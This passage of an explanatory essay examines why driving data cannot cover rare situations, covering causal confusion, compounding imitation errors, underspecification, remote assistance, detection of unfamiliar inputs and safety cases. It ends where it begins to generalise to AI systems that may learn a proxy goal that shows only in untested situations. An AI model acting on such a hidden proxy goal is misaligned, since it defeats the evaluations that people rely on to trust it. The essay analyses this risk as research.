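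The benefit of generalisation is smaller when the tail follows a power law. If the car learns about g others of similar rarity from each situation it encounters, the effect is the same as having about g times as much data. With g at 100, the unseen mass falls to a tenth when β is 2, but only to about 40% when β is 1.25. The exponent stays the same, so each further halving still requires multiplying the data by the same factor as before. To reduce that factor, a system would have to generalise more widely as it learned more, or apply lessons from common situations to very rare ones. The second seems realistic in some cases. For example, a car that fully understood wet and dry roads might need no examples of damp ones.

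Many rare situations are new combinations of familiar parts, and a system that learned the parts would not need to see every combination. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of this, in which a limited set of rules generates all the cases. The learner has far less to learn, but if some rules are much rarer than others, the rare rules form a long tail of their own. While many rules remain to be learned, the error falls with the same exponent as for a lookup table.

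Each case in this model also depends on several rules, and the learner has to know all of them. If a scene depends on ten rules, and the car has learned rules that account for 99% of all uses, it will handle only about 90% of such scenes. Learning the rules is still far better than memorising combinations of them, but the car has to learn them very thoroughly.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman similarly expects generalising from road data to help, but warns that a heavy tail could still defeat a process of driving, finding failures and fixing them. Developers can test how much generalising helps by removing every example of one kind of situation from the training data, such as damp roads or people directing traffic, then retraining the system and testing it on that situation. Repeating this for many kinds of situation, both common and rare, would show how well what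 the system learns from some situations applies to others.

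## Why do cars fail in situations their training seems to cover?

The unseen mass covers only situations missing from the data. A car can also fail in a situation that appears in its data thousands of times, because it learned the wrong thing from those examples. The two problems need different remedies, since more examples fill a gap in the data but can reinforce something learned wrongly. Koopman's definition doesn't separate them, because under it every such failure would be an edge case, and so a gap in training.

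Most of the evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict what a human driver did at each moment of a recording. Many of these networks are end-to-end, meaning one network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or steering commands. Nearly all are research models, so the results show what can go wrong in this kind of training, but not how often it goes wrong in a commercial robotaxi.

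### How small errors add up

Recordings of good driving show the road only from the positions that good drivers get into. When a network trained on them steers a car, a small error may bring it closer to the kerb than the recorded drivers ever went. The recordings don't show how to get back from there, so another error becomes more likely, even on a bend of a kind that the data covers thoroughly.

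Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard result. Let ε be the chance that the network departs from its teacher at any one step, measured in the states the teacher visits, and let T be the number of steps. The expected number of mistakes can then be as high as

T² × ε.

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 decisions, so there is about a 6% chance of a mistake. If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, the car would average 0.06 wrong decisions per drive. If the car never recovers, a mistake comes halfway through on average and makes the remaining 3,000 decisions wrong too, so the car averages 180 wrong decisions per drive. In that case, doubling the length of the drive doubles both the chance of a mistake and the number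 of decisions that follow it, so the average quadruples.

This is the worst case. It does occur in some tasks, but a car on a wide, straight road will often correct itself.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger, collects data in the states that the network itself gets into. The network drives, the teacher says what it should have done at each point, and the network trains again on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the number of mistakes grows roughly as

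u × T × ε,

where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the teacher takes over straight afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in the states the network visits. If a good driver could always recover within two seconds, u would be 20, and the average in the example would fall from 180 wrong decisions to 1.2. If a mistake is beyond recovery, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

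Ren and colleagues used commercial takeover recordings, which are similar to this method because they show a person correcting a situation that the software got into. But a developer can't let a car drift towards a cyclist just to record the correction.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network to imitate about 30 million examples from 60 days of continuous driving, and found that imitation alone was not enough. In 20 simulated tests, they started the car off-centre and at the wrong angle before a bend, and the network never recovered. Without recording more driving, they then created examples of the car drifting and recovering. They altered some of the recorded paths by shifting the midpoint up to half a metre, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and drawing a smooth route back. With these examples added, the network recovered in half of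 the tests.

### Misleading cues

A network can also predict a driver's actions correctly for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes. If engineers hide the dashboard in the training video, the network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

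This is causal confusion, in which the network treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause. A typical symptom is worse driving when the network has more information. De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simple control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. The networks still predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without the extra input or never matched them.

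In a driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, a network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The number of collisions varied a lot, so the exact ratio means little. More importantly, the prediction and driving tests ranked the networks in opposite order, so a developer who looked only at prediction error would have chosen the worse driver.

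De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off, then let it act with different subsets and keep the subset that performs best. Finding that subset took only tens of trials on two of the simple tasks. They had not tried the method on realistic driving, where there are far more possible cues.

In almost any driving data, waiting at red lights creates a misleading link between being stopped and staying stopped. If a recording has ten frames a second and the car waits for 30 seconds, it stays stopped after 299 of the 300 frames. A network that outputs "stay stopped" whenever the speed is zero is right on 99.7% of those frames, but a car it controls would never start moving again after stopping.

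In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in the CARLA simulator on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving by a program that knew the position of everything in a simulated town. They tested the networks in that town and in a second one, with different weather and amounts of traffic. Most of the best results came from only 10 hours of data, especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar conditions. As the amount of data increased, so did the share of drives that failed because the car stood still, which they call the inertia problem.

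All 100 hours of data came from a town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the later hours mostly repeated the same scenes and strengthened the same false association. This result doesn't show that more data is harmful in general. Baniodeh and colleagues used far more varied data from real roads and found that failures fell as they scaled up training.

Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and clear road ahead. This reduced the problem, but some cars still got stuck. In the unfamiliar town and weather, the share of successful drives rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

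### Do current models still do this?

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in Alpamayo-1.5, a current model much larger than the networks of 2019. It is an end-to-end model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. When the researchers put a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in a simulator, 58% of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activity whether an obstacle was there.

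The plan depended mainly on the car's recent speed. In clips of unusual events on real roads, removing the speed history changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. This is weak evidence on its own, because any sensible plan depends heavily on how fast the car is already going. A better test turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, eight metres ahead. The share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned path became 0.41 metres longer.

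The failure persisted when the model could react as it drove. In 24 simulated scenes, the car had to brake for a vehicle stopped ahead. It slowed slightly but hit the vehicle in 13 of the scenes.

Cercola and colleagues then added a correction that pushed each path away from the obstacle while the model was generating it. Collisions in those 24 scenes fell to zero without retraining, so the model could produce a safe plan. This version used the obstacle's exact position, which a real car wouldn't have. In single-plan tests at unfamiliar simulated sites, a version that read the position from the model's internal activity cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65% to 12%. Whether that would work outside the simulator is still unknown.

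Better obstacle recognition would not have fixed this, since the model already had the information. Training data may still be part of the cause. Cercola and colleagues point out that recordings rarely show a moving car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, because human drivers usually avoid that situation.

Other recent work finds that models depend too much on the car's own motion. *CausalVAD* (2026) reports that planning error rose sharply when researchers removed or heavily distorted a model's speed input. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reduces this dependence by processing the scene and the car's motion separately before combining them.

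If a cue is hidden from a network, the network may just rely on a different one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes "copycat" networks, which repeat their previous action. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drones, a network copied its last speed command. When the researchers withheld that command, the network relied on the drone's measured speed instead.

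*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each known case of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or expensive corrections from an expert, as in DAgger. It also describes a robot for which copying an input solved the imitation task exactly, so no amount of data could remove the shortcut. Some researchers attribute such failures to feedback between a network's actions and its later inputs rather than to causal confusion. The distinction makes little practical difference here, because under either explanation the network fails once its own actions replace the expert's.

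Standard tests can miss these shortcuts. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), a paper from Bosch, replaced a driving model's camera images with stored impressions of the same place from earlier drives. The model received the car's speed, acceleration and intended direction, but nothing about current traffic. It still scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 93.7 when it had cameras. It drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense, and the car's initial braking often indicated that the human driver was about to stop. This was usually enough because NAVSIM's basic test covers only four seconds.

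The model did much worse on two closed-loop benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine. So a high NAVSIM score doesn't rule out that a camera-based model ignores traffic, but the result doesn't prove that these models do. Adding a language model brings gains, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it is unclear whether they come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language.

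### When several rules fit the same data

A cue like the brake light improves a network's score in training, so every network trained on that data will tend to use it. In other cases, several rules fit the data equally well, and which one the network learns is arbitrary. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many models with equally good test scores.

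Researchers retrained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting values. The retrained versions scored about the same on ordinary test data, but their results varied on stress tests, which check how a model behaves under specific conditions.

Codevilla and colleagues saw something similar in two driving networks that differed only in their random seed. One was more likely to hit other vehicles, while the other often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. A developer that retrains its software could therefore release a version that passes all the old tests but behaves differently in situations nobody tested.

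Underspecification also helps explain why new combinations of familiar parts are difficult. In Koopman's example, a car must distinguish a pedestrian touching a fixed stop sign from a worker holding a loose one. Suppose every worker in the training data wears a bright vest and stands near roadworks, and no pedestrian does. The network could learn to rely on the vest, the roadworks or whether the pole is fixed in the ground, and each rule would give a perfect score. The rules give different answers only when, say, a worker has no vest or a cyclist in a bright vest leans on a fixed sign. The data covers people, vests, poles and signs, but it has no example that shows which rule is right.

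A modest number of examples that separate the clues might be enough, but all three rules would still score perfectly on a million more ordinary ones. *Language2Drive* (2026) discusses a similar ambiguity in cars that take instructions in words. If each training scene has one recorded path and one instruction describing that path, a network can learn the path from the scene and ignore the instruction. The training data for the SimLingo model addresses this by pairing the same scene with several instructions, each with its own correct action.

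Developers can check for such errors by changing one thing at a time. Bansal and colleagues ran 20 simulated scenes with and without a stop sign, and their final network responded correctly in all of them. But this method only tests the clues that developers think of.

Sometimes a car can't see the fact that should determine how cautiously it drives. Koopman mentions students who run from a bus across a busy road when a university class is about to start, and families who walk to worship on Friday evenings. An hour later, the car may need less caution on the same street. If the network's input doesn't include the time or anything about local habits, more recordings can teach it only an average response.

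### Penalties and rewards

Imitation training usually measures how closely the network matches a human driver. A deviation of 30 centimetres may count the same whether it takes the car towards an empty verge or a cyclist. Bansal and colleagues therefore added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. Their recordings contained no collisions, but altering the recorded paths created artificial ones for the network to learn from. They also switched off the reward for matching the human in a random half of the examples.

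The complete version recovered in all 20 of the off-centre tests. In another set of tests, it hit a parked car 10% of the time, compared with about half the time for the other versions. It also drove a real car, but it was sometimes too aggressive around slow vehicles, and Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. Although it drove far better than the version trained only to imitate, it matched the human path less closely on recorded driving.

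A later Waymo study used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions in a simulator and learns from a numerical reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, drew on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their reward penalised only getting too close to other road users or to the edge of the road, and imitation supplied everything else. These are the results after training on the most difficult tenth of the driving segments:

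| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of tests | Failures in all tests | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined method had 38% fewer failures on the hardest tests than the best of the other methods. Across all tests, it was no better than imitation in the simulator. It covered less distance, so some of the gain may have come from driving more slowly. However, Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the car much less safe. The simulated traffic didn't react to the car, which probably made the combined method's results look worse. In 15 of the 40 failures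 they examined, a replayed road user ran into the car after it had left the recorded path.

The choice of training data also mattered in the study. The network trained only by imitation failed in 9.7% of the hardest tests when it learned from all the recordings, and in 5.8% when it learned from only the hardest tenth. Adding the reward cut failures further, to 2.6%. The two remedies seem to complement each other.

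Training with a reward can correct only the mistakes that the reward penalizes. The reward used by Lu and colleagues doesn't cover obeying traffic rules, so a car could illegally pass a stopped school bus without penalty as long as it didn't come near anyone. They attribute a few of the failures in their study to this omission.

More recent methods change the training signal in other ways. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) argues that human paths contain unexplained variation that makes it harder for a network to learn, and takes some of its training signal from what the system perceives. Its method outperformed earlier ones on Bench2Drive but completed only 49% of the routes successfully. Other researchers train a network inside a learned model of traffic, where trial and error takes far fewer resources. Zeng and Dong report that this training can become unstable when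 the system works directly from raw sensor data.

### Are end-to-end systems harder to correct?

Koopman suggests why failures such as the school bus violations can persist after retraining. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes it easier to produce sophisticated behaviour but harder to remove bad behaviour, because engineers have to work out which training data would change it. In a system with separate parts, they can look for the part that went wrong, as investigators did after Uber's fatal crash.

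The hypothesis is plausible, and the history of causal confusion gives it some support. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiment, collecting more driving data, the obvious remedy for cars getting stuck, made them get stuck more often. But Cercola and colleagues greatly improved an end-to-end model without changing any of its parameters, so fixing such a model doesn't always require finding the right training data. Systems with separate perception and planning have their own weakness, because the planner can't respond to an object that the perception system has missed.

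Waymo's school bus failures are not good evidence for the hypothesis, because engineers traced the original fault to one feature within weeks, and at least one later violation followed a remote worker's mistake.

Researchers could test the idea by training both kinds of system on the same flawed data and measuring how much work it takes to remove the resulting fault without creating new ones.

### Which failures would more coverage cure?

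Training on more ordinary driving helps when a network has seen too few examples of something, and it can reduce the small errors that start a drift. But it doesn't teach the car to recover from a drift, because good drivers rarely get into the positions the car would need to recover from. To learn recovery, the car needs corrections from a person or artificial examples like Waymo's.

With targeted data, a network can also learn which of several rules is right, provided that its input contains the deciding fact and somebody knows which examples to collect. This is still data coverage, but it means covering cases where familiar clues disagree, which a fleet meets far less often than cases where they agree.

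Stopping a network from relying on a misleading cue usually requires a different training signal or a change to the network, because training on ordinary recordings reinforces its use of the cue. One of these changes is usually also needed when a small departure from human driving can have severe consequences, because the network doesn't learn from imitation alone which departures are dangerous.

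The school bus and work-zone failures probably had several causes. More examples could help a car recognise a closed lane, but more pictures of school buses wouldn't correct a car that already detects a stopped school bus and drives on to get out of the bus's way.

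## What do driverless cars rely on besides coverage?

Training data is only part of what keeps a driverless taxi safe. Companies also restrict where their cars drive, program them to stop when something goes wrong, keep people on call to advise the cars, and review new versions before release. Some add fixed rules that a neural network can't override. These measures catch some of the mistakes that remain after training, but several work only if the car detects that it is in trouble.

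### Limiting where the cars drive

A smaller operational design domain removes rare situations, so the car doesn't have to learn to handle them. In a mapped area, the car has a record of where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights should be, so its sensors mainly have to find what is moving and what has changed. Speed limits help because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about 40% as much distance to brake from 25 mph as from 40 mph. Companies can also suspend service in bad weather.

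An experiment by Huang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much worse a system performs outside the conditions it trained in. They trained the same planning model separately on NAVSIM data and on nuReasoning, their own set of long-tail clips. On the nuReasoning test, the version trained on NAVSIM scored 52.6 out of 100, and the version trained on nuReasoning scored 65.0. On the NAVSIM test, a version trained on nuReasoning scored 72.7, compared with 82.0 for the version trained on NAVSIM. Differences in sensors and scoring may explain part of these gaps.

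Companies also expand in stages. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company repeats its release review before it enters a new area, introduces a new vehicle or releases software that affects safety. The review also covers fleet size. A failure that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about twice a year in RAND's fleet of 100 cars, but every two or three weeks in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

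These limits can't exclude every condition the car isn't designed for, because a map doesn't show everything that happens in a place. Roadworks can appear overnight and a storm can arrive mid-trip, so the car still has to detect when conditions are outside its domain. Restrictions also reduce service. Waymo's halt to freeway driving prevents more incidents in freeway work zones but leaves riders without freeway routes.

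### Stopping when something goes wrong

A Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop without a driver's help. It usually does this by slowing down and pulling over, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. Aurora (2026), a driverless-truck company, told US senator Edward Markey that its trucks must stay safe even if a remote assistant never responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo gave a similar answer about what its cars do if they lose their connection.

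Stopping is a good response to many unfamiliar situations because the car doesn't have to understand them fully. It can avoid a strange object in the road without identifying it. But deciding where to stop, and whether to move afterwards, does take some understanding. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Staying put was sensible, given that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a woman along the road in 2023 while pulling over after a crash. Yet in Scottsdale a Waymo stayed on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes. No fixed rule about moving after a crash would have been right in all three cases.

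A stop can also shift the danger to other people. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives the example of robotaxis that stop in a traffic lane and block emergency vehicles. On a fast road, other drivers can also hit a stationary car. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

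*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how Waymo checks for bad stops before a release. Reviewers compare predicted rates of improper stopping, improper slowing and strandings (where a crew has to retrieve the car) with targets. They look separately at fast roads, delays to other vehicles and collisions that a stopped car might contribute to. This is a useful check on software that avoids crashes by stopping in every uncertain situation, though Waymo doesn't publish the targets.

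### What remote assistants do

When a Waymo reaches an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote agent, who might confirm what an object is or suggest a path around an obstacle. The driving software stays in control and can reject the suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

Other companies give their assistants different powers. May Mobility's assistants can approve a manoeuvre the car isn't normally allowed to make, but they can't steer. Tesla's can drive the car directly as a last resort, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and then drive at up to 10 mph.

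Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 vehicles driving more than 4 million miles a week. That is roughly 340 miles of driving per hour of an agent's work. At an average of 25 mph, there would be about 14 moving cars for each agent, so the agents clearly aren't driving them.

The staffing figures don't rule out frequent help, however. If every agent worked without a break and spent 30 seconds on each request, the cars could receive an answer every 2.8 miles. The true rate is probably much lower, but Waymo treats it as confidential. In its reply to Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven companies it asked, including Tesla and Zoox,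 refused to disclose how often assistants step in.

Markey's office also worries about delay, particularly because about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds from there and 150 from Waymo's US centres. At 25 mph, a car travels less than three metres in 250 milliseconds. That could matter a great deal if the agent were steering, but it matters much less when the agent takes several seconds to read and answer a yes-or-no question.

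### Four ways for remote assistance to fail

Koopman argues that remote assistance makes a car safer only if four conditions hold:

- The car has to detect that it needs help. If it doesn't, the best assistant in the world never sees the problem.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, which may require looking at what happened earlier. The current camera view may not show whether a person on the ground tripped or was struck, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
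- The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, requests arrived faster than agents could answer them.
- The assistant has to make the right decision, because the car may have no way to correct a wrong one.

If each condition held 98% of the time, independently of the others, about one difficult case in 13 would still go wrong.

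The school bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 clearly failed the fourth condition, because the car stopped correctly and passed the bus only after an agent gave it a wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part. Overseas staffing can't explain the error, because the agent was in Michigan.

The office has a stronger case when it doubts the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much more trouble rejecting an answer it asked for because it couldn't work one out itself.

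### Have the companies conceded the point?

Koopman claims that the industry has "already admitted defeat" on training cars to handle the long tail, because it relies on people to supply common sense in unusual cases. He doesn't think robotaxis are currently viable for general use without that help. The companies describe a much smaller role for people. Waymo says its agents provide advice and its software does all the driving. Tesla told Markey that it designs its system to drive safely in both common and uncommon situations without remote help.

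The two accounts are partly about different things. A car that stops and waits for advice may be safe without a person, as the companies say, but a taxi service full of waiting cars would not be viable, as Koopman says. The companies' use of remote assistance does show that they don't expect training to cover everything. But "defeat" seems too strong if Waymo's cars resolve most of their questions on their own. The Austin car would also have done better to stay stopped than to follow the human's advice.

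Markey asked for the share of requests in which a person's answer changes the car's plan, which would be the most useful figure. Rerunning a sample of those cases in simulation without the answer would show whether the car would have waited safely, blocked traffic or done something dangerous.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

Koopman's first condition is technically hard to meet because a neural network gives an answer whether or not it has seen anything similar. A network trained to sort objects into 20 classes will put a disco ball into one of them. The simplest warning sign is a low probability for the chosen class, but Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident when the input is unfamiliar.

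Another method trains several networks on the same data from different random starting values. They usually agree where the data settles the answer and may disagree elsewhere, so disagreement is a sign of an unfamiliar input. A third method looks at the network's internal activity, which is a list of numbers x, and measures its distance from the average μ for a known class:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

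where Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. An input far from every known class counts as unfamiliar.

All these methods need a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more strange inputs but also raises more false alarms. StreetHazards, a 2019 benchmark, measures this tradeoff on simulated street scenes containing objects missing from the training data. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to strange objects, the best method in the original paper also flagged about a quarter of the ordinary pixels. Later methods do much better on benchmarks of this kind, but the false alarm rate still matters because ordinary driving is so common.

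Suppose a detector makes one judgment per mile, catches 95% of long-tail miles and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. It would raise more than 30 false alarms for every correct one at the rate of long-tail driving that Waymo found in its logs. Waymo's agents could handle that, since each would receive three or four alarms an hour. But if the detector made a judgment every second with the same error rate, each agent would receive about 490 false alarms an hour.

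Benchmarks with strange objects test the easier part of the problem, because an unusual scene can consist entirely of familiar objects. When a person holds a stop sign, for example, the network's internal activity may look much like its activity for a pedestrian beside a fixed sign. A detector of unfamiliar scenes also gives no warning when the network has learned the wrong response to a familiar one. Detection helps only if the car then responds suitably, and one Waymo slowed down for a flooded road but kept going.

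The most important measure of a robotaxi's detector is how often the car should have asked for help and didn't. Data on how often cars do ask would not show this, even if companies published it. Reviewers could estimate the number of missed requests by checking a random sample of driving in which the car made no request.

### Fixed rules for safe distances

Some dangers are simple enough for an explicit rule. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye researchers proposed in 2017, defines how much space a car must keep and what it must do when the space becomes too small. Its best-known formula gives the minimum safe distance behind another vehicle:

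d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max).

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at a rate of up to b_max, and that the car behind accelerates at a rate of up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

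Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. Let the response time be half a second, the acceleration 2 m/s², the gentler braking rate 4 m/s² and the harder one 8 m/s². The distance is then

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres,

or about a two-second gap. If the assumptions hold, the car behind can always stop in time. This guarantee doesn't depend on whether the training data included the vehicle in front, so it applies equally to a van and a parade float.

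The minimum distance depends heavily on the chosen values. It falls from 40 metres to 13 if the car behind can also count on braking at 8 m/s². Cautious values leave gaps that other drivers will keep moving into. More optimistic values shorten those gaps but weaken the guarantee on a slippery road.

RSS also assumes that perception is correct. Suppose the vehicle ahead is stationary but the car's software estimates its speed as 20 metres per second. The safe distance is now about 65 metres, but the car still calculates 40. At 45 metres, it would treat the gap as safe when it was 20 metres too close. Mobileye addresses this with two separate perception systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, so that the car overlooks an object only if both systems miss it. If each missed one object in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss only one in 100 million. Heavy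 rain could affect both systems at once, though, so the true rate is probably higher.

Other RSS rules cover sideways distances, right of way, areas the car can't see into and evasive action. But keeping a safe distance doesn't stop a car from entering an empty closed lane or passing a stopped school bus when the road is clear. Preventing those failures requires separate rules, and the car has to recognise when they apply.

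The goal is also disputed. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but Koopman argues that blame is the wrong test. If another driver runs a red light and the robotaxi has time to stop, he wants to know whether it did. The RSS rule on evasive action narrows this difference by requiring the car to avoid a crash when it can do so without causing another.

### Do models that reason in language handle rare cases better?

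Many new driving systems start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of text and images. Engineers hope the model has learned about disco balls and crossing guards from the internet, even if no driving recording contains them. They then train it to plan a path, and often to explain its decision in words.

Huang and colleagues built a model of this kind, nuVLA, and compared it with other planners on nuReasoning's long-tail clips. Their score multiplies a collision score by a score for staying on the drivable area, then by a weighted average of progress (30%), comfort (20%) and similarity to the human driver (50%):

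| Model | Trained on nuReasoning clips | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Similarity to human | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD (no language model) | Yes | 88.9 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| DiffusionDrive (no language model) | Yes | 90.2 | 52.0 | 57.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | No | 90.3 | 33.8 | 50.5 |
| nuVLA, trained on paths only | Yes | 94.9 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| nuVLA, trained on paths and reasoning | Yes | 96.3 | 62.2 | 73.1 |

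The last two rows are the best evidence that learning to reason helps, because the two versions differ only in their training labels. Labels describing where things are, why the driver acted as they did, and what might have happened otherwise raised the overall score by about eight points.

Writing out the reasoning while driving didn't help. In a separate comparison, a version that did this scored 70.2, while one trained on the same kind of labels but planning directly scored 70.9. The version that wrote out its reasoning also took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2, and a car at 25 mph travels 19 metres in 1.7 seconds. The benefit seems to come from what the model learns during training. This fits Cercola and colleagues' finding that Alpamayo-1.5 could write that it should stop and still plan a path into the obstacle.

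General knowledge isn't enough for driving. Without extra training on driving, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% of multiple-choice questions about driving decisions correctly, but located things accurately in only 2.4% of questions about position. A much smaller model trained on the nuReasoning dataset scored 74% on the decision questions and 52% on the position questions.

It is less clear whether any of this helps in unfamiliar situations. The nuReasoning test clips are unusual for human drivers, but they come from the same company's logs and the same categories as the training clips. By Koopman's definition, many of them are no longer edge cases for nuVLA. Huang and colleagues tested transfer to NAVSIM only for the version of nuVLA trained with reasoning labels, so the result doesn't show whether the labels improved the transfer.

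Alpamayo-1.5 had a more encouraging result. It avoided collisions about as well as UniAD and DiffusionDrive, even though they had trained on these clips and it had not. Its low overall score came mostly from driving less like the human in the recording. However, it had trained on other driving data, so its broad pretraining may not explain how well it avoided collisions. The test was also open-loop, so it did not show how the models would handle the consequences of their own driving.

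*UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, adds a network that predicts future video, so the system can also learn from unlabelled driving recordings. It reports that the system performs better than earlier models and generalises better to difficult long-tail scenes. But its training and test data come from the same collections, including Waymo's rare-scene dataset. Leaving one kind of situation out of the driving data altogether would be a stronger test.

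### Making the case for release

None of these safeguards is sufficient alone, so a developer has to judge whether together they make the car safe enough. The developer can set out that judgment in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer reduces the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the system or restricting its use. The developer also has to search for unknown ones, for example through long test drives and randomised simulation, and keep monitoring for them after release. The standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but not to find every unknown hazard.

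Koopman led the original drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases first published in 2020. It requires developers to state their safety claims, support them with arguments and evidence, and have an independent assessor check the result. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls to consider, but it sets no crash rate or number of test miles. Once the cars are in use, developers must also monitor measures that could prove their claims wrong. If a company claims that its cars obey school bus signals, for instance, each violation is evidence against the safety case as well as a fault to fix.

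Waymo's release review uses twelve criteria. In collision tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the danger. It also predicts crash rates from real and simulated events, and separately checks compliance with traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. One criterion is how quickly engineers are still discovering new scenarios that could cause serious injury. This resembles a Good–Turing estimate, because frequent discoveries suggest that many remain. But Favarò and colleagues describe this criterion as a qualitative judgment and give no numerical targets for any of the twelve. They say that nobody can currently combine all the sources of risk into one number, so Waymo's safety committees use their judgment to decide whether to release the software.

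Waymo's standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Koopman considers this necessary but insufficient, because a car could drive as badly as an average 18-year-old without any single defect a regulator could identify. He would also require a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers, good defensive driving, compliance with road rules and no shift of risk onto groups such as pedestrians. He would reject a car that failed any of these, however well it did on the others. Waymo's criteria address many of the same concerns, but outsiders can't tell how demanding they are without knowing the targets.

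The review can also miss faults. The criteria Waymo published in spring 2025 already included compliance with traffic rules, but a software release on 20 August led its cars to pass stopped school buses. Waymo says it applies the review to safety-relevant updates, so that release presumably passed. The public sees only the faults that get through, so the review may be better than it looks. Waymo could correct this by publishing how many releases its reviewers have rejected or delayed, and why.

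## How far does the lesson carry over to other capable AI systems?

Driving suggests an argument about AI training in general, because nothing in it is specific to roads:

1. Finite training data leaves out some of the situations a system will meet.
2. A good average score puts no limit on how badly the system behaves in those situations.
3. Training coverage therefore can't rule out that the system has learned a proxy goal, which may show only in situations nobody included.

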